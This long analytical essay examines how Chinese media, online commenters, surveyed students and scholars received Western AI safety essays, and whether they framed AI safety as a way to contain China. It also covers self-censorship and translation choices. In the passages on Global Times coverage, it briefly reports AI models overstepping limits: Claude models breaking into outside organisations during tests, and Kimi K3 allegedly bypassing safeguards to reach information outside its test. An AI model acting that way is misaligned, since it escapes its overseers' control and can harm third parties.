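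The Zhihu thread was very different. It had at least 36 answers, or about one for every 4,300 views, and users repeatedly complained that the scenario was biased against China. One user asked why former OpenAI people "hate China" when so many of the company's staff were Chinese immigrants. Another, Hu Yiming, accepted that AI might advance quickly but objected to the anti-China framing, especially on semiconductor controls. A few people wanted Beijing to take a harder line on the United States or to "reunite with Taiwan".

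A complaint about bias fits none of the five claims, because someone can sincerely warn about AI while casting China as the villain. Two other users came closer, dismissing the scenario as "semi-science fiction" and suggesting that it might have been written to influence American policy. They were alleging a pretext, but not necessarily a wish to hold China back. The LessWrong post paraphrases these answers and gives no count, so the thread is evidence that such suspicion existed in April 2025, not that it was common.

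The users, who made the strongest complaints about bias, seem to have read the scenario in English, because the only full Chinese translation the researchers found had 105 views. They had therefore probably seen the passages that AI Era cut.

### Sixty-one sources on four essays

A larger study, *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026), analysed 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed four Western essays. Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, did the research during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and the online magazine AI Frontiers published it in May 2026.

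| Essay | Main argument | Chinese sources | Likely Chinese readership |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness", by Leopold Aschenbrenner | The United States should stay dominant through an AI Manhattan Project | 13 | Hundreds of thousands |
| "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang | States may deter each other from building superintelligence | 6 | Hundreds of thousands |
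| "AI 2027", by Kokotajlo and colleagues | The United States and China race to superintelligence | Over 20 | Over 1 million |
| "The Adolescence of Technology", by Amodei | Powerful AI brings several grave risks, and there are ways to defend against them | Over 20 | Over 1 million |

All four essays predict superintelligence within a few years and treat competition between the United States and China as a central theme. Amodei's January 2026 essay describes the Chinese Communist Party as an existential threat with a clear path to an "AI-enabled totalitarian nightmare". Any Chinese technology writer inclined to see Western AI safety as containment could have found much to cite in these essays.

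Technology media and online commenters mostly didn't describe Western AI safety as a means of containing China. According to Duff, 85% of the sources took no position on the content of the essay they covered. Only 43% mentioned competition between the US and China, almost always in passing. The share was 60% for sources on "AI 2027" and 18% for sources on Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology". AI Era's summary of Amodei's essay called him "gentle and elegant".

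Most of the sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and only six had more. The most viewed discussions were again on Zhihu, where threads about Amodei's essay reached nearly 280,000 views and those about "AI 2027" nearly 200,000. Major financial outlets covered all four essays, and Aschenbrenner's attracted another round of articles about a year after publication because his hedge fund was doing well. State-affiliated bodies gave the essays little attention. The Paper covered two, and a state-backed think tank discussed a third.

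The essays are mainly forecasts and strategic arguments, so the study provides little evidence of how the same media treat a treaty or a testing regime. Duff gives one example from outside his sample, a Chinese commentary on a panel that US senator Bernie Sanders held in April 2026 on the risk of human extinction from AI. The commentary, which several sites carried, emphasised Sanders's fears and his proposal for an international treaty like the nuclear agreements of the Cold War. But the speakers included the Chinese experts Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, so the event was unlikely to provoke complaints about exclusion.

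### How many could have been containment readings?

Duff did not count containment readings, but his figures limit their number. If 85% of the 61 sources were neutral, then 52 took no position and nine did. A writer who says in his own voice that an essay is a trick to hold China back has taken a position, so at most nine sources, or about 15%, can have said this. The same limit applies to the broad definition, since endorsing an effect, exclusion or double-standard claim about an essay is also taking a position.

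The real number was probably lower. Duff describes the coverage as serious and sympathetic, so some of the nine may have praised the essays. Others may have called them bad science, as AI Era's critics did.

Only 18% of the sources on Amodei's essay "The Adolescence of Technology" mentioned competition between the United States and China, and a source could hardly accuse him of containing China without mentioning it. The reported percentages would fit 12 of 20 sources on "AI 2027" and four of 22 on Amodei's essay, although Duff puts both totals above 20. If those counts are right, no more than about four sources could have called Amodei's essay, the one harshest about the Chinese government, a means of containment.

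Duff chose the four essays and collected what he could find about them, so the 61 sources are not a random sample of Chinese coverage. If they were, the 95% confidence interval for the share that takes a position would be about 8% to 26%. The share with containment readings could be lower, even zero. Outlets also copy one another. If copying made the 61 sources equivalent to only 30 independent ones, the interval would widen to about 6% to 31%.

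The calculation also depends on Duff's judgement of what is neutral. He reports no second coder, so we can't measure how often another coder would agree with him. If he wrongly classed three sources as neutral, the limit would rise from nine sources to 12, or about 20% of the total. Zhihu threads are especially hard to classify because dozens of people with different opinions write in each one, and he does not explain how he classified them.

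The limit also does not apply to readers. Six sources had more than 100,000 views each. If all six were among the nine that took a position, a large part of the audience could have seen the claim that Western AI safety is a means of containing China. There is no sign that this happened, but it is consistent with the percentages.

An editor who thinks Amodei is a fraud may still summarise his essay neutrally because readers enjoy predictions of doom. The figures therefore put a limit on how often technology writers could have made the accusation in print, but not on how many of them believed it.

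### What the editors left out

Some of the changes Duff found were slight. 硅星GenAI, a Chinese account that covers AI, summarised Amodei's warning about the Chinese government as a general warning about people who misuse AI to seize power. A headhunting firm translated his essay and changed "CCP" to "large state entities". Wall Street News (华尔街见闻), a prominent financial site, translated nearly all of the essay, including his general argument about authoritarian misuse of AI, but dropped the paragraph that singled out the party as a threat.

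Duff also mentions an AI Era timeline of "AI 2027" that leaves out China. It appears to be the same timeline as the one in the LessWrong post, so the two studies are not fully independent evidence of the practice.

Wall Street News cut the paragraph about the party from Amodei's essay, although it is the best evidence for the accusation that AI safety is an American plot. This suggests that the site was not trying to turn its readers against Amodei, since an editor with that aim would have had good reason to keep it. But the cut also means that readers saw a less provocative essay than the one he wrote, so their reaction is poor evidence of how they would have responded to the original.

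It is unclear who decides on such cuts, but self-censorship is the most likely explanation according to both Duff and the LessWrong post. Readers in China could open the "AI 2027" website without special software, although its scenarios include a coup against the party. The LessWrong post argues that censors worry mainly about material that could mobilise large numbers of people, and that writers made the cuts themselves because they feared losing their accounts or worse. Duff adds that some Chinese sources discussed the passages about China openly, which would be surprising if the state had ordered everyone to remove them. He also thinks technology readers are more interested in new models than in geopolitics.

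The website being unblocked in China is weak evidence of official tolerance. A reader of the LessWrong post pointed out that China's firewall blocks sites from a list, and that even popular new sites can take months to be added. An obscure English website could stay unblocked because no censor had noticed it, regardless of what editors had heard from their superiors. Self-censorship remains the most plausible explanation, though neither study includes interviews with the editors.

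Some omissions may not have been political. One Bilibili user uploaded the first 46 minutes of a three-hour podcast interview with Kokotajlo and his co-author Scott Alexander. The LessWrong post treats the omission of the rest, which included a section called "Race with China", as a sign of editorial caution. But the user uploaded the first four sections in order and then stopped, perhaps because translating subtitles for the whole interview would have taken too much work. The omitted part also included the section on misalignment, so viewers missed much of the safety argument as well as the geopolitics.

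The difference between 60% and 18% is also fairly easy to explain. The plot of "AI 2027" depends on the race with China, whereas a translator can remove one paragraph of Amodei's essay without readers noticing. Criticism that names the party is also more dangerous to republish than a story about a fictional Chinese company.

Writers sometimes disguise sensitive material instead of cutting it. Liu Wei's blog calls China 东大, roughly "the big one in the east", and the article on Juejin, a site for programmers, presents the scenario as science fiction. A search for only the word "China" (中国) could miss articles that use a substitute name, and these may be among the frankest.

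### Technology sites after Amodei's September essay

Both studies came out before *We Must Pace the Frontier*. After that essay, some of the Chinese internet's largest sites carried articles that interpreted it as an attempt at containment. On 13 September 2026 Sina published Beijing Daily's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), whose headline accuses America's "tech right" of taking aim at Chinese AI with a Cold War script. The article made a claim about motive, saying that the proposal seemed to promote "anti-involution", the Chinese term for ending self-defeating competition, and that it had torn the disguise off some people in American technology.

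The year before, a portal owned by Sina had carried AI Era's timeline, which left out China. Sina distributes articles from thousands of publishers, so carrying the Beijing Daily article does not mean that Sina's own view had changed. Beijing Daily is the newspaper of the capital's party committee, but Sina tagged the article as technology news. A researcher who sampled Sina's technology pages would therefore count a party newspaper's opinion as one from the technology media.

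Guancha, a nationalist news site in Shanghai, was less accusatory. In the headline of its article on the Phoenix portal, *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), it complained that Americans drag China into the argument whether or not they want to slow AI down. It described Amodei's requirements, including strict verification of any agreement with Beijing and a slowdown that preserves the lead of the United States and its allies. But its opening line said American technologists feared both that AI would run out of control and that China would overtake them, without claiming that their safety concerns were a means of containing China.

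Hu Xijin, the former editor of Global Times, took much the same position. According to *美大佬喊「AI煞車」* (2026), an article in World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States, he said the essay reflected a real rise in AI risk and also continued Amodei's hostility to China. He thought people would inevitably see the slowdown as a way both to control the risk and to suppress competitors. Global Times, in contrast, had called the safety argument a cover.

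The columnist She Zongming objected to Amodei acting as a referee for AI. His DoNews column, *AI是《九阴真经》，但Dario Amodei不是王重阳*, compared advanced AI to a secret martial arts manual in a Jin Yong novel. In the novel, Wang Chongyang wins the right to guard the manual, locks it away and forbids his own disciples to study it. She Zongming thought the fears about AI were well founded, but he argued that Amodei could not play Wang's part, because a guardian must have everyone's respect, make no money from selling the manual and be acceptable to every school as a judge. His complaint about money resembles the one that Xiao Qian and the Fudan researchers made. The site showed a count of 6,685 for the column, which is small compared with the readership of the essays in Duff's study.

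Other outlets continued to publish summaries. In *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, 龙 reported for Wall Street News on the television interview that Amodei gave the day after the essay appeared. The article covered his fears about biological weapons, his three steps and his father's death from an illness that became curable a few years later. It also noted talk that a slowdown would hurt AI shares. Its account of the interview does not mention China, but this time the site may not have cut anything, because Guancha reports that Amodei did not name China in the footage that CBS released.

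HK01's *AI進化太快恐失控！Anthropic倡減速 OpenAI為安全同意踩煞車*, a long and sympathetic summary, softened the essay by saying that Amodei wanted the United States to impose the new restrictions on its "rivals". HK01 is a Hong Kong site, so the mainland's rules for online media do not directly explain this wording. The article called the combination of a speed limit and a protected lead the most contradictory part of the plan, but blamed this on the unwillingness of companies and countries to slow down first.

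A handful of articles cannot show how technology media as a whole responded, but they suggest that the clearest accusation on these sites came from a party newspaper, while commentators who wrote for themselves were more likely to combine a real fear of AI with distrust of Amodei. A proper test would repeat Duff's method on the September essay. If the neutral share fell far below 85%, the chip curbs or the state media campaign could explain it. A researcher could try to separate the two by comparing articles from the first few hours with those published after the Global Times editorial.

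### What people write in the comments

The harshest language about Anthropic in September came from users of discussion sites. ChinaTalk traces much of it to a personal blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Liu writes kernels, the low-level code that makes AI models run fast on chips, and expected AI to match him within a year. He feared a future in which a few technology companies control the best AI and everyone else has only weak versions. He wrote that Anthropic permanently controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

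Liu objected to one company's monopoly and did not accuse Anthropic of inventing the danger. He thought AI was becoming extremely powerful, described the race as cruel and said he had joined it only because others would continue without him. His comparison was offensive, but his view does not count as a containment reading under either definition.

The technology sites Huxiu and 36Kr and the state-owned Yicai covered the post sympathetically. Commenters on Zhihu, on the lifestyle app Xiaohongshu and under the post overwhelmingly supported him. Some called Anthropic "techno-fascist" and "barely human". ChinaTalk concludes that Chinese technologists are starting to believe that only anti-Chinese ideology motivates the American AI community. If so, this view of American motives may be spreading among the people who know that community best. However, the insults ChinaTalk quotes in support are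 about arrogance, alarmism and power, not about AI safety being a pretext for holding China back. The conclusion may well be right, but it is one observer's impression, and people who comment on a DeepSeek researcher's blog are likely to admire DeepSeek.

The earlier omissions may have made the September essay more shocking. The ChinaTalk writer describes explaining Amodei's thinking to a Chinese man who had worked around AI for years and read machine learning papers. She told him that Amodei believes in liberal democracy, expects AI to give countries enormous power and therefore wants democracies to keep the lead. The man was baffled that there was nothing more to it. Chinese readers who knew Amodei mainly through summaries that left out the passages about the party would have had little chance to learn his reasons. But this man travelled widely and worked closely with researchers, so censored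 summaries are at best part of the explanation.

Comments that attract attention are also a biased guide to opinion. In *Diversity, Rationality, and the Diffusion of Online Populism*, Su and Li used language models to rate Zhihu threads on ten populist issues. Threads that were less rational or had more varied opinions drew more comments and likes. The study did not cover AI, but if the pattern holds there, the most popular threads about Anthropic will be angrier than is typical of the site.

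Larger studies of Chinese online discussion are possible. *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China* (Mao and Shi-Kupfer, 2021) analysed a large sample of posts from WeChat public accounts and Zhihu and found scholars, people in the industry, journalists and ordinary users among the participants. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Mao and Shi-Kupfer wanted to know how people discussed the ethics of AI, who shaped the discussion, and how groups' opinions compared. They did not aim to measure suspicion of Western motives, and they published a year before the American chip controls of October 2022.

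Someone could apply the same method to Zhihu answers about Amodei's two essays. Bilibili may be less useful, because the two videos about "AI 2027" in the LessWrong post had one comment in total.

The comparison between articles and comments is therefore weak evidence at best. Observers found more hostility in online discussions than in the technology press in both April 2025 and September 2026. But some Zhihu users take the danger from AI very seriously. Duff quotes one who compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner in the back of a car whose front has already gone over a cliff.

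### What Chinese students have told pollsters

Surveys could reach people who never comment online. In April 2024, Corvino and Li surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University, which train many of China's future officials and engineers (*Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, 2024). None of their nine questions was about why Western governments, companies or scientists warn about AI.

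The paper's discussion of the results mentions that some observers see Western "AI doomerism" as a possible attempt to hinder technological progress in developing countries. The students were not asked whether they agreed.

On the closest question, almost 61% of the students disagreed with the statement that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, while about 26% agreed. (The summary at the top of the published article misprints the first figure as 7%.) People who think American concern about safety is a complete sham seem unlikely to regard American cooperation as essential, but a student whose position was conditional distrust could also have disagreed with the statement.

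Corvino and Li also asked the students about a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, an idea taken from the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter. About 43% opposed it and 35% supported it. Opposition does not imply suspicion of Western motives, because 80% of the students expected AI to do more good than harm and only 17% worried that it could threaten humanity's existence. Those who supported the pause may not have known that the proposal came from the West.

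People who oppose a pause can still support safety rules. In the same survey, 85% wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI. Corvino and Li cite an earlier poll by the Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing organisation run by Zeng Yi. Only 27% of its respondents wanted to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, but almost 91% supported a mandatory framework for ethics, safety and governance for large models used in social services.

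The students' answers may not have been candid. They found the survey on bulletin boards that only current students can use. Their answers were anonymous, but they had to give their WeChat IDs to receive a payment of 3 to 20 yuan. Corvino and Li warn that the questions on regulation and on cooperation with the United States were politically sensitive, and that most students' answers to both matched the government's preferences. A direct question about American motives would have the same problem. It would also be hard to guess which answer a cautious student would consider safe, because officials call for cooperation while state newspapers allege a plot.

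A list experiment would reduce that risk. The researcher gives half the students four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus a fifth, such as "Western countries warn about AI mainly to hold China back". Each student reports only how many statements they agree with, so nobody has to reveal an opinion on the fifth. If the averages were 2.1 and 2.4, about 30% of the students would agree with the fifth statement. This estimate would be less precise than one from a direct question. With a thousand students and answers that typically vary by about one statement, the margin of error would be roughly 12 percentage points, so the true share could be from 18% to 42%.

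## Differences between Chinese-language and English-language texts

China's state newspapers publish in English mainly for foreigners and in Chinese mainly for readers at home. An editor can therefore try to reassure Washington in English and please patriotic readers in Chinese. A researcher who reads only the English articles may mistake diplomatic messaging for domestic opinion.

When Chinese writers expect foreign readers, they may leave out the accusation that AI safety is a means of containing China, and they may also exaggerate their own fear of AI. If they did either, Chinese-language texts would contain more accusations or less fear than English-language ones. Few texts in the two languages are similar enough to test this, but those from 2026 differ less than one might expect.

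### Global Times in English and Chinese

Chen's English report of 14 September quotes two experts, Xin Qiang and Ma Jihua. Xin, the deputy director of Fudan University's Center for American Studies, said Americans worried that China would catch up faster if they slowed down or tightened regulation. He said they were therefore focusing more on containing China, while safety and long-term risks were "in danger of being pushed aside". This is nearly the opposite of the view that AI safety is a means of containing China, because Xin thought the focus on containment was drawing attention away from safety.

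He came closer to the usual accusation when he said that AI governance should not become a tool to lock in technological advantages or constrain other countries. But he was warning against that outcome, and did not say that Western safety proposals already worked that way. Ma, a technology industry analyst, said that countries should not use AI development to "contain competitors", but he was not talking about safety proposals. A search for the word "contain" would find both men's remarks, though neither made a claim about the motives behind Western AI safety.

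The table compares Chen's report with the report that quoted Xiang Ligang, Liu Shaoshan and Xiao Qian, and with the newspaper's Chinese-language "Cold War playbook" editorial.

| | English report on Amodei's curbs | Chen's English report | Chinese editorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | The curbs are "driven by commercial interests" | A "race mind-set" and fearmongering may fragment global governance | America's "tech right" brings out a Cold War script against Chinese AI |
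| Who makes the case | Xiang, Liu and Xiao | Xin and Ma | The newspaper itself |
| Main complaint | Anthropic is protecting its business | Washington neglects safety to stay ahead of China | The slowdown plan is a cover for containing China |
| Real safety risks | General remarks by the experts | Four of 22 paragraphs | Accepts that they exist |

Chen's four paragraphs cover break-ins by Claude models at outside organisations during tests, criminal and military misuse of Claude, and OpenAI's announcement that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's critical threshold for hacking ability. Chen took all of this from the companies' disclosures and did not question it. The Global Times report on Amodei's curbs describes no incidents, but it ends with Liu's view that good governance means ensuring "that humans retain ultimate control, regardless of who develops it".

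Even the headline of that report varied. Global Times called the curbs "hostile" and "groundless" in the version that People's Daily Online reprinted, while the link below Chen's article uses the milder wording "draw skepticism, criticism". A study that coded only headlines could classify the same English article in two ways.

The newspaper group also published an in-depth report in Chinese, headlined 美AI巨头抹黑中国，背后算计藏不住 (roughly, "American AI giants smear China and cannot hide the calculations behind it"). The text was not available for comparison, so it is unknown which experts it cites, what it claims and how much space it gives to safety.

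The headline is weak evidence of the containment view. 抹黑 ("smear") refers to false claims about China, which need not concern AI safety. In June the newspaper's social media team used the word in *成了“中国水军”？这些美国人气笑了* (2026), a mocking article for domestic readers about an OpenAI report that accounts linked to China were meddling in American arguments over AI. 算计 ("calculations") implies a hidden motive, which could as easily be profit as containment.

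The English reports mostly accuse the leading AI companies of seeking profit. In one of them, Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told Global Times that the companies wanted to turn a short lead into "lasting institutional barriers". Many Americans agree with that accusation, so the editors may have chosen it with foreign readers in mind. Evidence that the Chinese report mostly alleged containment would support that explanation.

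The editorial is a better test, since quotations from it are available in both languages. According to HK01's *Anthropic籲放緩AI發展 環時：美國「科技右翼」端出冷戰劇本*, the Chinese text alleged that the plan's real purpose was to contain Chinese AI and exclude China from global governance. Foreign outlets quote the same charges in English, probably from the newspaper's own translation, so the editors do not seem to have softened them. Much of the large difference between the Chinese editorial and the English news reports comes from the type of article rather than the language.

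Global Times can also be harsher in English than it was in those two reports. Its article *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI* (2026) discusses an American security firm's allegation that the Chinese model Kimi K3 could bypass safeguards and reach information outside its test. Wang Shouyang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and two colleagues told the newspaper that running "security tests" on Chinese models and publishing the risks was "a typical tactic for manufacturing a chilling effect". They meant that the tests would scare companies away from Chinese models, which is close to a claim about motive.

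The accusation has some support. Global Times cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source described a push to publicise possible backdoors in Chinese models instead of banning them. It also quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who recommended creating "large amounts of regulatory risk" around the models. This does not show that the allegation about Kimi K3 was false. The newspaper treated that allegation mainly as evidence of American intentions, whereas Chen accepted similar news about Claude as fact. These articles suggest that Global Times takes a safety failure more seriously when the model is American.

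### One commentary, several versions

A July commentary in Science and Technology Daily allows a closer comparison because the same journalist worked on both the Chinese and English versions. Brian Mast, a US congressman, had called the United States the "superhero" of global AI and China the "supervillain". In *谁才是全球AI领域的“超级反派”？*, Hu (2026) replied in Chinese that such remarks were meant to make further suppression and containment of China's AI look legitimate.

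Hu then made a different charge, that Washington was restricting the release of America's own best models in the name of *anquan* when its real aim was to keep other countries behind. He cited the June export controls on two Anthropic models and the limited release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to partners vetted by the government. Hu thus claims that safety is a pretext, but the alleged victims are all foreign countries, not only China.

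Eight days later the newspaper published a one-paragraph English version, Tang (2026), *Who Is the Real 'Supervillain' in Global AI?* It keeps the complaints that American companies shut out Chinese users and that Washington was turning AI into a weapon, but omits the charges of containment and of using safety as a pretext.

Tang may have left this out for lack of space, though the omission looks like diplomacy. In the longer English version that Science and Technology Daily printed on 18 July, Hu and his colleague Liang Yilian did accuse Washington of wanting to preserve its supremacy. They toned down the opening only slightly, where Hu's Chinese text calls the American remarks 离谱 ("outrageous") and the English calls them "such rhetoric".

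The bylines also changed. The newspaper credited the Chinese text to Hu, the summary to Tang and the longer version to Liang and Hu. Science and Technology Daily's website credited the longer version to "Staff Reporters". Counting authors could therefore make one man's argument look like the opinion of several people.

### Is the fear of AI staged for foreigners?

Some foreigners suspect that Chinese experts talk about AI safety to make the West slow down while China carries on. Karson Elmgren's Logogram article on three Chinese scientists is evidence against this, since most of their statements were in Chinese, for audiences in China, and nobody promoted them in English. This would be a very inefficient way to mislead the West, because the main effect was to make Chinese listeners worry about AI.

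This is a good argument against the idea that the statements are staged for foreigners, but it does not show that the scientists believe what they say. Elmgren accepts that experts avoid contradicting the party and sometimes repeat a message because officials have told them to. He also thinks an expert is more likely to be pretending to be far-sighted if their interest in safety is recent and shallow.

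Another weakness is that well-known Chinese scientists must know that foreign analysts translate their speeches, so what they say to a Chinese audience is not completely private. But that would hardly explain why Huang Tiejun has kept returning to the subject for a decade.

In its Chinese-language editorial, Global Times accused Amodei of plotting against China, but it also conceded that rapid progress in AI had brought real safety risks and a danger of losing control, and called this a problem for all humanity. Its Chinese readers would probably have accepted the attack on Amodei without the concession. The editors may have included it only to sound reasonable, but they were not expressing concern only to foreign readers.

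Limits on domestic speech can also hide both support for the containment view and disagreement with it. Chinese scholars who think American safety researchers are sincere may keep quiet when newspapers are calling Amodei a Cold Warrior, while those who think the researchers are frauds may not say so during the week of a summit. Chinese-language texts aren't aimed at a foreign audience, but the people writing them still have to consider censors and employers.

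### Scholars who write for both audiences

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua has written about AI safety and relations with the United States in both languages. Her English article, *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, appeared in May 2026. Her Chinese essay, whose title means "AI safety: a topic for cooperation that China-US relations should not neglect", is in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026), a collection that her centre published in June. She opens the essay by describing the discussion before Trump's visit to Beijing, so she must have written it at about the same time as the English article.

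Xiao's basic position is the same in Chinese and English. Her Chinese essay opens with a concern about AI being placed solely in a framework of technological competition (技术竞争), while in English she objected to a framework of "technological containment". The two phrases may not correspond, but if they do, she was blunter with a foreign audience than with a Chinese one.

Her sharpest public remark, on Amodei's commercial motive, also appeared in English, but she may have made it in Chinese and Global Times may have translated it. Chinese experts quoted in the newspaper's English articles did not necessarily write their remarks for foreigners.

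Xiao is an unusually favourable case. Her centre has held 14 unofficial dialogues on AI with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since October 2019, so its scholars are used to explaining their views to Americans. Each side has also published three reports on AI terminology, presumably because the two sides had been using the same terms to mean different things.

Lu Chuanying and Cai Yue of Tongji University wrote for a more domestic readership in *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段* (2025), published in a Chinese academic journal. They describe American AI policy under Trump as driven by national security and increasingly reliant on sanctions, but they see considerable room for the two countries to work together on AI safety, technical standards and the spread of intelligent weapons. They combine distrust with support for cooperation, as Xiao and Fu Ying do when writing for foreign readers.

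CICIR researchers wrote a harsher Chinese text, which the newsletter Sinocism translated as *The U.S. Enters the Trump 2.0 Era of AI Containment Against China* (2025). They accused Washington of spreading American AI around the world while suppressing China's influence. Their complaint is about technology diplomacy, so despite the title, it is not evidence that CICIR sees AI safety as containment.

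### Translating 遏制, 打压 and 泛安全化

遏制 (*ezhi*) means to stop something from growing or spreading. Chinese writers use it for inflation and epidemics as well as rival powers, so "contain" and "curb" can both be correct translations. Unlike "curb", "containment" reminds English readers of the Cold War.

The Global Times editorial shows how much the translation of 遏制 ("contain") can matter. United Daily News' *美國巨頭以安全為由 陸官媒：AI新倡議是新冷戰劇本* (2026), a Taiwanese report, quotes two sentences that use the word. In the first, Global Times complains about the essay's many 遏制 clauses aimed at China, which KPBS, a public broadcaster in San Diego, translates as "containment provisions". In the second, it alleges that the plan's true purpose is to 遏制 Chinese AI. CoinGape's *China Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Plan as "Cold War Playbook"* translates this second use as "curb", and La Opinión, a Spanish-language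 newspaper in Los Angeles, translates it as *frenar*, "to brake".

The second sentence contains the accusation about motive, that safety is a pretext. An English search for "containment" would miss it but find the remark about Amodei's clauses, which include chip curbs he openly proposed.

The word 打压 (*daya*), usually translated as "suppress", combines "hit" and "press down". The Chinese delegation's complaint in Geneva about "restrictions and repression" looks like a translation of the stock phrase 限制打压. "Repression" suggests police and political prisoners to an English reader, but the complaint was about technology policy. 打压 describes harsh treatment without specifying whether the reason is safety, profit or rivalry.

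Hu's commentary uses both words together, but in the sentence about the "supervillain" remarks, which is not about AI safety. His claim that safety is a pretext comes later and uses neither word. The translator of that passage must also choose between "safety" and "security" for *anquan*. The passage reads as an attack on AI safety if the translation is "under the banner of safety", but as an ordinary complaint about export controls if the last word is "security". Hu's examples fit either translation, since the government restricted the models over what they could do in foreign hands.

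The term 泛安全化 (*fan anquanhua*), meaning to treat too many things as matters of *anquan*, raises the same difficulty. If a Chinese official says that countries should not 泛安全化 AI, the translation "should not overstretch national security" makes the statement an objection to blacklists and chip controls, while "should not exaggerate the safety problem" makes it a dismissal of the danger of AI. The first is nearly always the better translation, because Chinese officials normally use such language about trade and technology restrictions.

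"Overstretching security" is an accurate translation of 泛安全化, but it sounds like a complaint about bad judgement. A speaker may go on to say that Washington does it to suppress (打压) Chinese companies, and a coder who has only the first half of the sentence would miss that alleged motive.

A coder who has only the English translation often cannot tell which Chinese word the writer chose. Fudan's English version of Guancha's interview with Cai Cuihong, *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), refers to a campaign to "hem in" China's high-technology industries. "Hem in" could translate 遏制, 打压 or 围堵 ("encircle"). The phrase comes from the introduction, so it may be the interviewer's and not Cai's.

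The Chinese wording is sometimes clearer than the English. When Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry condemned "fearmongering" in September, he could have meant warnings about China or about runaway AI. United Daily News quotes him in Chinese as condemning "spreading all kinds of threat narratives" (威胁叙事). The Reuters reporter's question had mentioned the claim that a Chinese advantage in AI could threaten national security, so Guo was probably rejecting the idea of a Chinese threat, though "all kinds of" could cover both types of warning.

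## How translators and report authors select what outsiders read

An accurate translation can still mislead readers about Chinese opinion if the original is unusual. Most foreigners who follow the Chinese debate about AI read only what a few newsletters, think tanks and university projects have chosen. The editors choose texts that seem important, new or useful to policymakers, without trying to show how common an opinion is.

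### What the main channels look for

The most specialised channel is Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, which mainly covers what Chinese officials, companies and experts are doing about safety. *AI Safety in China #26*, for instance, reports government warnings about an AI agent called OpenClaw, a new AI safety working group at the standards committee TC260, and a state-backed institution's decision to test for more of the extreme risks. An editorial accusing Amodei of plotting against China is not safety work, so the newsletter may leave it out without anyone intending to hide it.

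Concordia reports bad news as well as good. Issue 24 of AI Safety in China pointed out that the government's arms control white paper discussed AI and dangerous chemicals but left out other ways AI could help people build weapons or launch cyberattacks.

Concordia AI published twelve posts between 22 May and 29 October 2026, and no headline or subtitle mentions the view that Western AI safety is a means of containing China. Five of the posts are about Concordia's own reports, events and testing platform. The posts themselves may discuss the view, but someone who skimmed the list would learn that China's AI regulator worries about loss of control without learning that state newspapers suspect the West of using AI safety to contain China.

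Concordia also publishes a long report, *State of AI Safety in China*, and released the 2026 edition in July. For one part of the spring 2024 edition, it stated its selection rule and published the full list of papers. It collected papers on the safety of advanced AI that had "substantial contribution from Chinese authors" and appeared between April 2023 and May 2024. This is a good sampling frame for technical papers, but their authors have little reason to discuss American motives.

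Concordia's online collection of expert opinion is less useful for measuring how common the view is. It translates about one article by each of ten leading Chinese AI safety scientists, according to *China x AI Reference list* (Wagner, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), a reading list for newcomers. Like Elmgren's choice of scientists, the collection probably leaves out those who dismiss the danger of AI.

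Other projects concentrate on policy documents. DigiChina, at Stanford University, has translated and explained Chinese technology policy since 2017. At first it mostly translated new laws and regulations, but Graham Webster of DigiChina says in Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan* that translation has become a little less important. After translating China's draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, DigiChina announced only four more pieces in its email newsletter before the end of February 2025, all of them essays, reports or expert discussions.

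Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translates standards, white papers and industry reports, and readers can request others. Its translations can arrive late. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* on generative AI standards includes a draft that appeared in Chinese in April 2024 and in English in November 2025, seven months after China issued the final version. CSET had not found a public copy of the final text. Drafts and white papers help readers learn what Chinese companies must do, but their authors seldom speculate about why Americans fear AI.

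Sinification, a newsletter founded by Thomas des Garets Geddes, is more likely to include such speculation because it focuses on international relations (RUSI, *Thomas des Garets Geddes*), and writers in that field discuss American intentions as part of their work. Des Garets Geddes aims to show the world as China's "establishment intellectuals" see it. In 2026 the newsletter began producing monthly editions with another China newsletter, Sinocism (2026), so its selections now reach more readers.

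The most explicit rule belongs to Interpret: China, a translation project at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. CSIS considers five things:

- the affiliations and reputation of the author and publisher
- how widely people cite the document
- whether it shows the range of debate
- whether it represents the official line or makes a new argument that could affect policy
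- whether its authors mean to signal a position to readers at home or abroad

These criteria suit a policymaker with time for one article. But an article may qualify because its argument is new, while the twentieth to repeat a common opinion has little chance of being selected. The archive could therefore overrepresent opinions that are rare in China.

Tanner Greer, who directs the Center for Strategic Translation in the United States, says in City Journal's *Parsing China* that the Chinese Communist Party itself translates most of its highest-ranking documents. He adds that the most authoritative documents generally use the most guarded language. Much of the material one or two levels down, such as newspaper editorials and textbooks for party schools, is not available in English.

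Greer's example is a national security study guide that warned officials about Western attempts to overthrow the party through popular protest. The guide was not about AI, and Greer presumably chose it because it was striking, but it suggests that the documents foreigners can read most easily may express the least suspicion of the West.

### Ten articles and a vote

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, sometimes lets readers of his newsletter, ChinAI, choose what he translates next. He summarises ten recent Chinese articles and asks readers to vote, with votes from paying subscribers counting for more. This process is unusually open because anyone can see the nine articles that lost, though not the ones Ding left off the list.

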